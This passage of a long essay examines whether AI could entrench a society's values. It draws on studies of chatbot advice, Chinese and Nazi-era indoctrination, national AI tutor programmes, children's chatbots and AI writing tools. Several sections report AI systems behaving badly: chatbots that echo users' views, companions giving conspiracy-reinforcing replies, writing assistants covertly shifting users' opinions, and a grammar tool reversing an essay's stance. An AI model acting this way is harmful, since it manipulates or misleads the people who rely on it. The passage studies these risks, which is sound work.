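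Part of the effect may come from a habit of saying no, though the consequences for policy would be the same whatever the cause. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes a study in which language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did, and leaned towards "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing. A model that answers "no" both to introducing a policy and to repealing it will protect the status quo without having any view about it. Two of the models in Barmettler's study voted against 83% to 94% of the Swiss proposals, and rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates.

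The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating. For cars, the chatbots recommended electric models more often to users in Norway, where they are very popular, than to users in Canada. But in both countries, they recommended electric models at a lower rate than people were already buying them. This resembles the lag in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, where an assistant slows people's change but still changes as they do.

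A bias like this would favour a carbon tax or a coal subsidy equally, as long as the policy was already in place. It would therefore be fairly good at preserving an ideology but poor at spreading one. If a government forced through an unpopular law, assistants would then tend to advise officials to leave it alone, even though nobody had asked them to defend it. Wynes suggests that users ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This is easy to do, but users, like the students in Beijing, first need a reason to try it.

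### Beliefs that people leave to a chatbot

A chatbot's advice has more lasting effects if people adopt it as their own opinion. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) use the term "belief offloading" for relying on an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief. They compare it with cognitive offloading, such as storing passwords on a phone to save mental effort. Unlike a stored password, a belief guides what people do and which other beliefs they accept.

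They set three conditions: the person holds the belief at least partly because of what the AI said, reasons or acts on it, and continues to be guided by it in other situations. In their example, a newcomer to the English city of Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and the newcomer keeps shopping there. In time other people see the newcomer as posh, and so does the newcomer, who might otherwise have chosen the cheaper Aldi and never wanted that identity.

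The paper is conceptual and doesn't establish how often any of this happens. The supermarket is also an odd example, because the main changes are to a habit and a self-image. In the persuasion experiments, most of a single conversation's effect on political attitudes wore off within months, so many conversations would meet the first condition but few would meet the third. People who act on a belief every week may hold on to it longer, but those experiments did not test that.

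Guingrich and colleagues worry that, because most people who use chatbots use one of a few, an update to those models could shift a whole population's beliefs in one direction. This is almost the opposite of entrenchment, since whoever controls the models can easily change the beliefs of a population that relies on them, though anyone else would find it hard. If the developer discovers a mistake, it can correct the answer within a day for everyone who asks, as Facebook did with its rule. But the correction won't reach people who adopted the old answer as their own view and stopped asking.

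Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, identifies a different source of delay. Developers train AI on records of the past, while democracy often depends on people voicing knowledge and preferences they have never expressed before. If AI systems increasingly decide what counts as public knowledge, and then learn from the result, the public's picture of itself may become outdated. Wihbey calls this "epistemic anachronism" and warns that it could lead to lock-in.

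The worry is weaker for news now that assistants can search the web, but it is stronger for values, because nobody can search for an objection that no one has yet put into words. Polling, one of Wihbey's three examples along with journalism and content moderation, illustrates the problem. Suppose a polling company saved money by using a model to predict voters' answers instead of asking them. The results would probably look accurate for a while, because most opinions change slowly. If people then began to turn against an accepted practice, as the British did against the slave trade, the poll would still show approval. Politicians who relied on the poll would see no reason to reconsider, and people with doubts would think they were alone.

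## School textbooks, AI tutors and the values of the next generation

Children are still forming their opinions, while adults who consult a chatbot already have their own. Values often change because a new generation grows up thinking differently from its parents, so a government that could reliably teach children to think as it wished would prevent much of that change. Studies of China and Nazi Germany found that state efforts to do this through textbooks, teachers and youth groups had lasting effects but fell well short of control.

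### China's new politics textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010, China replaced the politics textbooks used in the last three years of school. The head of the committee that wrote the new books predicted that they would "influence an entire generation of young people". The books taught that the government's authority rests on the rule of law and that markets left to themselves cause waste and inequality. They also distinguished orderly political participation, which takes place under the Communist Party's leadership, from the disorderly kind.

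Provinces adopted the books in different years, so Cantoni, Chen and colleagues could measure their effect in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Two students from the same province who started high school a year apart could have studied entirely different books and sat different versions of the university entrance exam. In 2013, Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared how views changed between year groups in provinces that switched books and in those that did not. For example, if trust in officials rose by 0.3 points where the books changed and by 0.1 where they didn't, they would attribute 0.2 points to the new books.

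| What the government wanted students to think | Effect of the new books |
|---|---|
| Officials are trustworthy and bribery is uncommon | Moved towards this view |
| China is democratic, but democracy needs limits | Moved towards this view |
| Free markets need correcting by the state | Moved towards this view |
| Ethnic minorities and the Han majority are one people | Slight movement towards it, not statistically significant |
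| The environment deserves more protection | Slight movement away from it, not statistically significant |

The significant changes were mostly between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation. They were no smaller among students who had left school earlier. Trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not change, so the books had not made students more trusting in general.

The new books probably changed some opinions by teaching facts. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new ones were more likely to know that Chinese villages elect their heads. Someone who learns this might reasonably rate China as more democratic.

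Students might also have given the answers they thought were expected, but 65% of them rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale, which counts against this. A more serious problem is that only about 19% of the university's undergraduates took part. Cantoni and colleagues later gave a paper version to 347 students who had ignored the first survey. Eight of the 12 measures moved in the same direction as before, but the results on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders were quite different. The finding on trust in officials is therefore more reliable than the one on limits to democracy.

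The new textbooks persuaded a median of 8% of the students who would not otherwise have held a given view. The equivalent figure for uncensored news in Chen and Yang's experiment was 44.8%. Most of the students in that experiment must have used the new textbooks too, because they started high school in about 2009 or later. Foreign news still lowered their trust in the government after three years of lessons.

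### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

The Chinese students answered the survey within four years of leaving school. Germans who grew up under the Nazis answered similar questions more than half a century later. From 1933 to 1945, German schools taught racial hatred in every subject. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook were about racial ideology.

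Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to look for lasting effects of the indoctrination. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they share the blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. Among people born before or after the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, even though the youngest were about six when the war ended.

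About nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not meet the definition. Some may have held these beliefs in 1945 and lost them later, which surveys from the 1990s cannot show. Milder prejudice was also more common in this group. On a seven-question scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 0.35 points more than everyone else, whose average was 3.15.

Nazi teaching had more effect where people already agreed with it. Parties that campaigned only on antisemitism had stood in German elections since the 1890s. Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply that growing up under the Nazis raised the share of committed antisemites by about 4 percentage points in districts where these parties had won no votes before the First World War, and by about 8 points where they had averaged 10% of the vote. Voth told Sokol (2015) that indoctrination "has to be compatible to something people already believe".

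These are the votes of whole districts, so they don't show what individual families believed. Parents are a likely link, though. A former member of the Hitler Youth recalled that children born into Nazism had no chance unless their parents resisted it and passed on their opposition, which few did. In China, by contrast, Cantoni and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the new textbooks changed the views of Party members' children and other students, although the two groups differed in their political attitudes.

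It is also hard to know how much of the German effect came from schools. Voigtländer and Voth found that the effect was no larger in places with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi Party members, and concluded that lessons and youth groups had probably caused most of it. But all German children had these lessons, so there was no similar group without them to compare them with. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, and comparing birth years cannot fully separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of school.

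Some of the hatred seems to have reached the next generation. In towns where Nazi teaching had the most effect, people born after 1945, and even those born after 1975, were more antisemitic than the towns' voting before 1914 would predict.

### Whether schooling counts as coercion

Neither case was free of coercion. Nazi Germany forced children into both school and the Hitler Youth. In China, students used the new politics textbooks after the nine years of schooling required by law, but anyone who wanted to go to university had to learn their contents for the entrance exam. Many democracies also fine parents who keep their children out of school.

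This kind of coercion makes children attend lessons and write the approved answer in an exam, but it can't make them believe the answer. Most of the Chinese students whose views differed from the textbooks' seem to have kept their own. The way lessons change opinions may therefore be non-coercive, but the system that makes children attend them is coercive.

The distinction matters because the lessons may change students' views only if attendance is compulsory. Most of the students in Beijing ignored foreign news even when they could read it for free, and students might also skip politics lessons if they were optional. Neither study can test this, because no comparable group of students was free to skip the lessons.

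Compulsory schooling can also work against entrenchment, because children from closed communities meet teachers and classmates from outside them.

### What a tutor adds to a textbook

A child who doubts a textbook has to ask a teacher, a parent or a friend, who may disagree with the book or with one another. An AI tutor can ask what the child finds unconvincing, reply to that point and keep answering for as long as the child has questions. In the British persuasion experiments, supplying facts had more effect than tailoring arguments to the listener. If children respond the same way, a tutor may influence them more by always having another answer than by knowing each child well.

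An AI tutor can standardise the explanation as well as the text. Every Chinese province except Shanghai used the same politics textbooks, but thousands of teachers explained them. The reform was also supposed to bring more discussion and less memorising into lessons, yet students noticed no significant difference in how they were taught. The government found it much easier to replace the books than to change how teachers taught. If one AI tutor taught every child, its owner could change both the text and the teaching at once.

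A government could change an AI tutor's lessons overnight, whereas China's new textbooks took six years to reach all the provinces that adopted them, partly because each province had to train its teachers first. Faster updates would help a government spread an ideology, but they would also help its successor remove it. An AI tutor could therefore preserve a set of values only as long as the people controlling it wanted it to.

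The German results suggest that the people around a child can limit what a school achieves. An AI tutor might weaken that limit if children asked it questions instead of going to parents, teachers or friends who disagreed. But in a home where everyone shares the same prejudice, the tutor might be the first to question it. Which happens more often would depend on what the tutor says and whom the child would otherwise have asked.

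AI tutors can record doubts that a child would never express in class. A school could use this record to improve its explanations, which would help maintain the society's values without coercion. If a government used it to identify and punish disloyal families, it would be enforcing those values by coercion. Children who suspected this would probably stop asking the tutor awkward questions, so it could no longer address their doubts.

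### National programmes in late 2026

Estonia's AI Leap programme began with teenagers aged about 16 and over. According to estonia.ee, the original plan covered 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers from September 2025, and another 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers a year later. Teachers received their accounts first. Students waited until late January 2026 because, as Apolitical explains, schools had no legal basis for using AI in formal teaching until parliament changed the law in December. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the learning app has since reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. The programme is expanding across general and vocational education this school year, according to a notice of 13 November 2026 from Eurydice, a European network that describes national education systems.

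*Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) describes "Socratic" versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that guide Estonian students' reasoning and avoid giving them the answer. This approach might make students less likely to accept whatever the tutor says, although leading questions can also steer them towards a conclusion.

The foundation that runs AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from ethicists at the University of Tartu, who finished it in June 2026. One of the 12 risks it lists is "value drift", meaning that an app controlled by an outside company might convey values that conflict with the fundamental values of the Estonian state. The e-Governance Academy similarly warns that "these tools carry the culture of their makers". The assessment also lists building an Estonian alternative as a risk, because it might be less capable and less secure.

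A state-built tutor would also give the government more control over what children learn. Protecting a country's values from a foreign company is reasonable if those values are democracy and equal rights. But a government could use the same argument to treat any change in young people's values as a technical fault. One safeguard is that AI Leap's organisers monitor the programme and can change course if something fails (Euronews, 2026).

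Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026) reports that in discussions with 950 teenagers at 18 Estonian schools, students most often made the point that AI could not replace teachers and classmates. The official programme does not yet cover basic school, which comes before upper secondary, but its chief executive, Ivo Visak, says in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that pupils there already use AI on a massive scale.

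El Salvador has expanded AI tutoring faster, from ten schools in 2024 to 1,000. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) describes a World Bank-backed reform that gives pupils virtual tutors, tracks their learning in real time and aims to reach about 500,000 of them. President Nayib Bukele says 171 pilot schools scored about as well as Germany and Sweden on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). The tutors may not fully explain these scores, because the pilot also included teacher training and new teaching methods, according to Graterol, in *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para “transformar la educación pública”*.

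Replying to Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, Bukele also promised "fantastic news" about its use in schools (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*). If all of a country's pupils learned from one company's model, both the company and the government would have a say in how it described politics.

China is more cautious about letting young children use AI alone. Its education ministry's 2025 guidelines say primary school pupils should not use open-ended generative AI without supervision. China's rules on generative AI also require any AI tutor offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so its answers would have to be consistent with the textbooks.

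One developer may end up supplying many countries. In January 2026, OpenAI launched Education for Countries, which helps governments and universities adopt AI, Fintech Baltic reports. Governments might demand different versions, as Estonia did, but the versions would still share an underlying model and many of its tendencies.

Randomised trials published in 2026 had mixed results on whether AI tutors help students learn. Google DeepMind reported gains in maths in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low found that lessons in Tennessee produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor, while Liu and colleagues found that access to a tutor lowered grades at an American university. These trials measured scores and grades, and no published trial seems to have tested how tutors affect children's values.

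### The chatbots that children choose for themselves

Much of children's contact with AI happens outside any school programme. In November 2026, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, found that 81% of the children aged 8 to 17 it surveyed had used a chatbot in the previous six months. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) cites this figure as part of a series on another Ofcom report, *Artificial Intimacy*, about AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. The 81% covers every kind of chatbot, including those used for homework, so it does not show how many children have a companion.

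An AI companion could influence children's values more than a tutor does, because children may tell it things they would not tell a teacher. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, ran 180 test conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants on ten AI systems. Children of the Digital Age reports that about one in thirty replies from mainstream chatbots was high-risk, and that companions did worse than general-purpose assistants. Mainstream chatbots also gave harmful replies more often as conversations went on, mostly ones that reinforced conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the tests show only what the systems might say to a child. They did not measure whether a child would believe it.

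Governments have started to consider age limits. A European Parliament resolution described by Fintech Baltic calls for requiring a parent's consent before children under 16 can use "AI companions that pose risks to minors". Such a rule would protect children from products made by strangers, but it would also give more control to parents, some of whom might want an AI system that shields their children from every view other than the parents' own.

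### A homeschool group in the year 3000

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, described in 2025 how such parents might preserve their beliefs for a thousand years. In his scenario, the most commonly feared disasters do not happen. AI systems broadly do what people want, no person or company seizes power, and everyone receives enough of the new wealth to live without working. Governments also leave families fairly free to decide how much of the outside world their children encounter.

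Religious parents already try to limit this contact, but it is hard work. They have to check books and films, find alternative lessons and live near families who agree with them. The material they find is often less appealing than what everyone else has, partly because a small community has only so many good writers and teachers. AI could remove this disadvantage. It could write thousands of gripping novels that fit the community's beliefs and teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution. It could also read every message a child receives.

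Parents would also have better reasons to isolate their children, because the outside world really would be dangerous. Shlegeris expects AI to produce extremely addictive entertainment and to speed up cultural change. AI labour would be so cheap that it could be worth putting the equivalent of years of planning into manipulating an ordinary person. Today only the very rich attract that much effort.

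Leaving mainstream society also makes it harder now for a community's children to find work, because they may lack qualifications and contacts. That disadvantage would disappear if nobody needed a job. Finally, if medicine stopped people from ageing, the elders who set a community's rules today could still be in charge in the year 3000, instead of being replaced by children who might disagree with them.

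In one of Shlegeris's examples, a pastor asks an AI system how more contact with AI will affect the congregation. The system replies that the members will keep their faith if they use AI to defend it, and will lose it otherwise. It then recommends filters, monitoring and lessons that prepare children for doubt. Some members follow this advice and keep their faith for a very long time.

Optimists reply that people would not choose this if they thought about it carefully. They think that, given enough time and good arguments, homeschoolers would see that the geological evidence contradicts a young Earth and would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. Shlegeris thinks this reply wrongly assumes that everyone shares his friends' priorities. In his view, most people would rather keep a belief central to their identity than adopt whatever they would believe if they were wiser and better informed.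 If an AI system told them their faith was unfounded, they would switch to a different system that disagreed.

Optimists may be right about what people would conclude after long reflection, even if Shlegeris is right that many would refuse to begin. The age of the Earth matters very little in daily life, so a family could be wrong about it for centuries without any practical harm. False beliefs about medicine would be harder to protect, unless an AI doctor used correct ones without telling the family.

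The scenario is weaker where it assumes that the community's defences would work almost perfectly. Outsiders would have powerful AI too, and some would want to reach the children. The community would also depend on whoever supplied its AI, and an update could bring the "value drift" that worries Estonia. The community could avoid this by running its own copy of a model, but that copy might fall behind the AI that outsiders used to get past it.

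Such a community would probably not be free of coercion, either. Adults might stay willingly, but parents who read their children's messages and punish them for looking at forbidden material are enforcing a rule. The children would also never have compared the alternatives. Derek Black began to question white nationalism only after leaving home for college, and an AI tutor as good as a university would remove one of the main reasons to leave.

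Even if control over beliefs worked, it would not necessarily lock in a society's values. A few isolated communities could keep their beliefs forever without affecting anyone powerful. Shlegeris suggests they might matter more if a future society gave votes only to people who were alive when advanced AI arrived. He would find such communities sad even if they had no influence. He isn't confident that any of this will happen.

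### How many people leave isolated communities

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, already limit schooling, technology and contact with outsiders. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The children choose as young adults whether to join the church, and the Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that about 85% or more do.

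Up to about 15% of each Amish generation never join the church, but the population keeps growing because couples have about five or more children on average. With five children per couple and 85% joining, the community more than doubles each generation. With two children per couple and the same joining rate, it would halve in a little over a century.

Some people do not join freely. Relatives may refuse to eat with baptised members who leave, and neighbours may refuse to do business with them. Losing one's livelihood in this way comes close to coercion, especially for someone who left school at 14. Shlegeris's community would have less of this power over its members, because they would not need to earn a living.

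Retention can also change a great deal. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of American Jews, 83% of adults under 30 who had grown up Orthodox were still Orthodox, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over. Some of the younger people may have left since, and many Orthodox Jews do not live in isolated communities, but a difference this large is a reason not to project today's Amish retention rate very far ahead.

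If people stopped ageing, a community could last without new children as long as few enough adults left. For half of today's members to remain in the year 3000, no more than about one in 1,400 could leave each year, or roughly 4% over 60 years. The Amish figure of 15% counts young people who never join, and adults who have committed might well leave at a lower rate. It therefore seems possible for the community to last a thousand years, if its AI is as good as Shlegeris imagines.

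## AI writing tools and the words needed to object

People who come to doubt what they were taught still have to explain their doubts to others, which is hard when no word exists for what is wrong. Carmita Wood, for example, left her job in Cornell University's nuclear physics department in the 1970s after persistent, unwanted sexual advances from a professor. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not explain why she had left. She said her reasons were personal, and the state rejected her claim. Some women then planned a public meeting about such experiences, and when they needed a name for them, someone suggested "sexual harassment".

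The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses Wood's case as her central example of what she calls hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their own experience. Fürst (2023) explains that without the concept, Wood found it harder both to understand what had happened and to explain it. The professor also lacked the concept, but this did not harm him.

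Nobody planned this gap, but the dictatorship in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) creates such gaps on purpose through Newspeak, an official language from which it keeps removing words. People can still say that a dog is free from lice, but "free" no longer has a political meaning. The dictatorship aims to make disloyal thoughts impossible by leaving no words for them.

AI writing tools might have a similar effect without a dictator. If most text passes through a few AI systems that favour the words and arguments common in their training data, concepts that people need for dissent might fade or never spread. Much of the research cited in support of this worry is about people's writing style or opinions, not whether they have those concepts. Someone can pick up adjectives that chatbots often use without changing any opinions, and a person who does change an opinion can still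 have all the words needed to defend the old one.

### Changes in style

There is good evidence that AI changes how people write while they are using it. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza for the food and Christmas for the festival.

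The suggestions made the Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. They also shifted Indian writers towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse, although both effects were small. About half of the Indian participants' text came from the AI, and some of them described their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) calls the underlying problem "generative hermeneutical ignorance", meaning that AI systems' lack of cultural understanding can lead them to erase or misrepresent marginalised groups.

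People also keep some of AI's vocabulary after they stop using AI. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), since extended to cover podcasts up to April 2026, analysed 824,634 episodes of mostly unscripted conversation. It compared how often speakers used words that ChatGPT favoured with an estimate of how often they would have used them without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

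In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues had a chatbot play a picture-guessing game in which it consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

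It is less clear that writing as a whole has become more uniform. Researchers often measure this by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating how similar the lists are. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that some versions of this measure mainly track text length. An earlier study by Liu had found that comments by conservatives on a Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, while those by liberals on a similar forum changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of this difference remained. After accounting for length, they found no sign that either side's comments had become more uniform since ChatGPT's release. An apparent convergence on technical question-and-answer sites also disappeared, because it had come from answers getting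 longer.

The evidence from controlled experiments is stronger. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who saw an AI-generated idea produced short stories that were more alike, and Liu and Shu still found this effect when they reanalysed the experiment. Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that AI made style more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same, according to a summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026).

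### Changes in opinion

Writing tools can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

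People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences. The favourable assistant roughly doubled the odds of such a sentence, which would raise the share to about 44%. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant also influenced the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences, so laziness doesn't fully explain its influence. Most participants thought its suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with it.

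Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, participants wrote about standardised tests in education, and an assistant that favoured the tests shifted their attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Participants who only read a list of the same arguments before writing shifted less, so the arguments cannot explain the whole effect.

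The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and measured people's opinions weeks beforehand. Some participants learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned it immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinions. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about ChatGPT did make people harder to persuade, perhaps because it linked ChatGPT to a party they opposed. People may also find it easier to argue with a chatbot than with a sentence they partly wrote.

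Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 people who watched replays of their own sessions. The writers often began judging the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas. Topics raised in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers accounted for words copied directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could edit everything.

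The researchers made these assistants far more one-sided than an ordinary email program, and they measured opinions only shortly after the writing task. The effect may mostly fade, as the effect of a persuasive chatbot conversation does, unless people encounter the same bias every day.

An AI tool can also change the opinion in a text without changing the writer's mind. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

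In another part of the study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on AI produced nearly 70% more neutral essays. But they had chosen to rely on it, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

### Whether AI removes words

None of these experiments shows that anyone lost a concept. The people who wrote in favour of social media could still have written against it. The podcast study comes closest to a direct test, because Yakura and colleagues also looked at words that ChatGPT tends to avoid. Podcasters picked up some of the words ChatGPT favours, but they did not start using the avoided words less.

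Some of the additions were also temporary. Use of "delve" began to fall in 2024 and ended up 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. By then people recognised it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected.

Even if a word did disappear, people could probably still have the thought it expressed. Psychologists have found that vocabulary has a limited effect on thinking. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. In a 2007 experiment by Jonathan Winawer and colleagues, Russian speakers were quicker to tell two blues apart when they had different names in Russian. English speakers had no such advantage, but they could still see the difference.

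The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that Pirahã speakers could match a row of objects one for one while it was in view, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Lacking number words made exact quantities harder to remember, but not impossible to grasp. Similarly, Wood knew that something was wrong and left her job over it before it had a name.

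People also invent words when they need them. When Chinese censors blocked the hashtag #MeToo in 2018, internet users wrote "rice bunny" instead, because the Chinese words for it, *mi tu*, sound like "me too". Censors can block each new expression once they notice it, but users can coin another. This is strong evidence that controlling vocabulary is not enough to prevent dissent, since the Chinese government has far more power to remove words than any writing tool has.

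But "rice bunny" was a new name for an idea that its users already had. Anyone who did not know the code would have seen a post about a rabbit, and many probably scrolled past it, given how well friction works in China. The users also knew which word the censors had blocked. People whose writing tool never suggests a word have no such clue, so they have no reason to invent a replacement.

### How AI could slow the spread of a new word

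People can organise around a new concept only after it has spread. Wood could object on her own, but once the practice had a name, women who had never met could recognise that the same thing had happened to them, and lawyers could build cases around it. The public meeting took place in 1975, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that sexual harassment could violate federal civil rights law. Even if a writing tool only delayed the spread of such a term, it could prolong an injustice by years.

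*Social concepts, labels, and conceptual change* distinguishes gaps caused by problems with a concept's content from those caused by its failure to circulate. AI may well help established concepts circulate. Someone in Wood's position today could tell a chatbot what happened and learn the name for it within seconds. But a model's training data may contain few or no examples of a concept that is only a few months old.

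Language models used to handle new words badly. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) found that adding a single new word to a text reduced machine translation quality by an average of 43%. Recent models do better, and many can look up an unfamiliar word online. They can also invent words. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of Korean, gave models a simulated social setting and reminded them that words can be formed. GPT-3.5 Turbo coined a word 0% of the time, while commercial models from 2025 and 2026 did so between 65% and 100% of the time, though the simulation covered only 25 words.

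The same study found a weakness that matters more for dissent, because political movements often give new meanings to old words. When a familiar word had taken on a new meaning, a model could still interpret it the old way even after the researchers supplied the correct definition.

"Sexual harassment" might have been easier for a model, since it combines two familiar words whose meanings suggest the whole. In *New Words for Old Wrongs*, Maitra (2018) argues that such labels help because they present an experience as a new instance of something people already know how to judge, but warns that they can also distort the experience. A writing tool that always offered the closest existing label could make such distortions worse. In 1975, a tool trained on the text of the time might have suggested that Wood's professor was "flirting".

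Models also tend to miss arguments that few people make. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading language models on the same questions. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without anxiety about germs, while one human writer discussed the religious meaning of purification.

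Kim and colleagues then told the models to vary their arguments as much as possible. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made. New moral ideas usually start as arguments that hardly anyone makes. But the models wrote these essays alone, and a person working with one could supply the missing idea.

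Whether such an idea then spreads depends partly on how developers update their models. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who each have a preferred style but also conform to an AI system. If λ is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1, each writer eventually settles at

final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the AI's style

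Suppose that one writer in ten would naturally use a new word 20 times in every 10,000 words, that nobody else would use it, and that λ is 0.5. The equations then give these results:

| AI system | Uses by the one in ten | Uses by everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| One shared model that never learns the word | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| One shared model, retrained on everybody's writing | 11 | 1 | 2 |
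| A personal model for each writer, trained only on that writer | 20 | 0 | 2 |

A model that never learns the word halves the word's use. Retraining restores its average use and also introduces the word to people who would not otherwise have used it. Personal models preserve the differences between writers but do not introduce the word to new people. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that writers may conform more than is good for them as a group, because each gains from clear, standard prose while everyone shares the loss of variety.

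A term like "sexual harassment" spreads mainly when people hear it, find that it fits their experience and start using it. The model leaves this out because it treats people's preferences as fixed. Nobody has measured how AI affects the spread of a new political term, so the growth rates in this example are invented. If the number of people using a new term grew by 50% a year, it would take about 17 years to go from 1,000 users to a million. If writing tools halved that growth rate, it would take about 31 years. The term would fail to spread at all only if the tools slowed adoption so much that more people stopped using it each year than started.

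## What the cases have in common, and whether entrenchment could last without enforcement

Even if writing tools delayed a new political term by 14 years, that would be far from fixing a society's values permanently. The effects researchers have measured in the other cases fall similarly short of lock-in.

| Case | What is controlled | Who maintains it | Punishment behind it | Longest persistence measured | What reversed it, or could | Kind of support |
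|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's internet controls | Access to foreign and sensitive material | The state, through companies | Yes, for suppliers and prominent critics, but rarely for readers | 18 months of ignoring foreign news despite free access | Newsletters and small payments; sudden blocking of a popular app | Evidence |
| Beliefs that outlived their teachers | Attitudes to Jews in German towns; East German views of the state | Families and local customs; the communist state until 1990 | None found in the towns; yes in East Germany until 1990 | About 600 years; 27 years after reunification | Trade and migrants; life under new institutions | Evidence |
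| Chatbots that repeat users' views | Answers that people take to be independent | Nobody on purpose | No | None in people | Less trust in the chatbot; outside evidence | Model, with weak evidence from real chats |
| Assistants for rival worldviews | Arguments and interpretations | Developers, and users who choose them | No | 5 to 10 months, for one conversation | Questions that events can settle; fading between conversations | Scenario, with experiments on persuasion |
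| Echo chambers | Whom people trust | Leaders and members | Not necessarily | No systematic measurement | Friendship with an outsider | Theory and individual cases |
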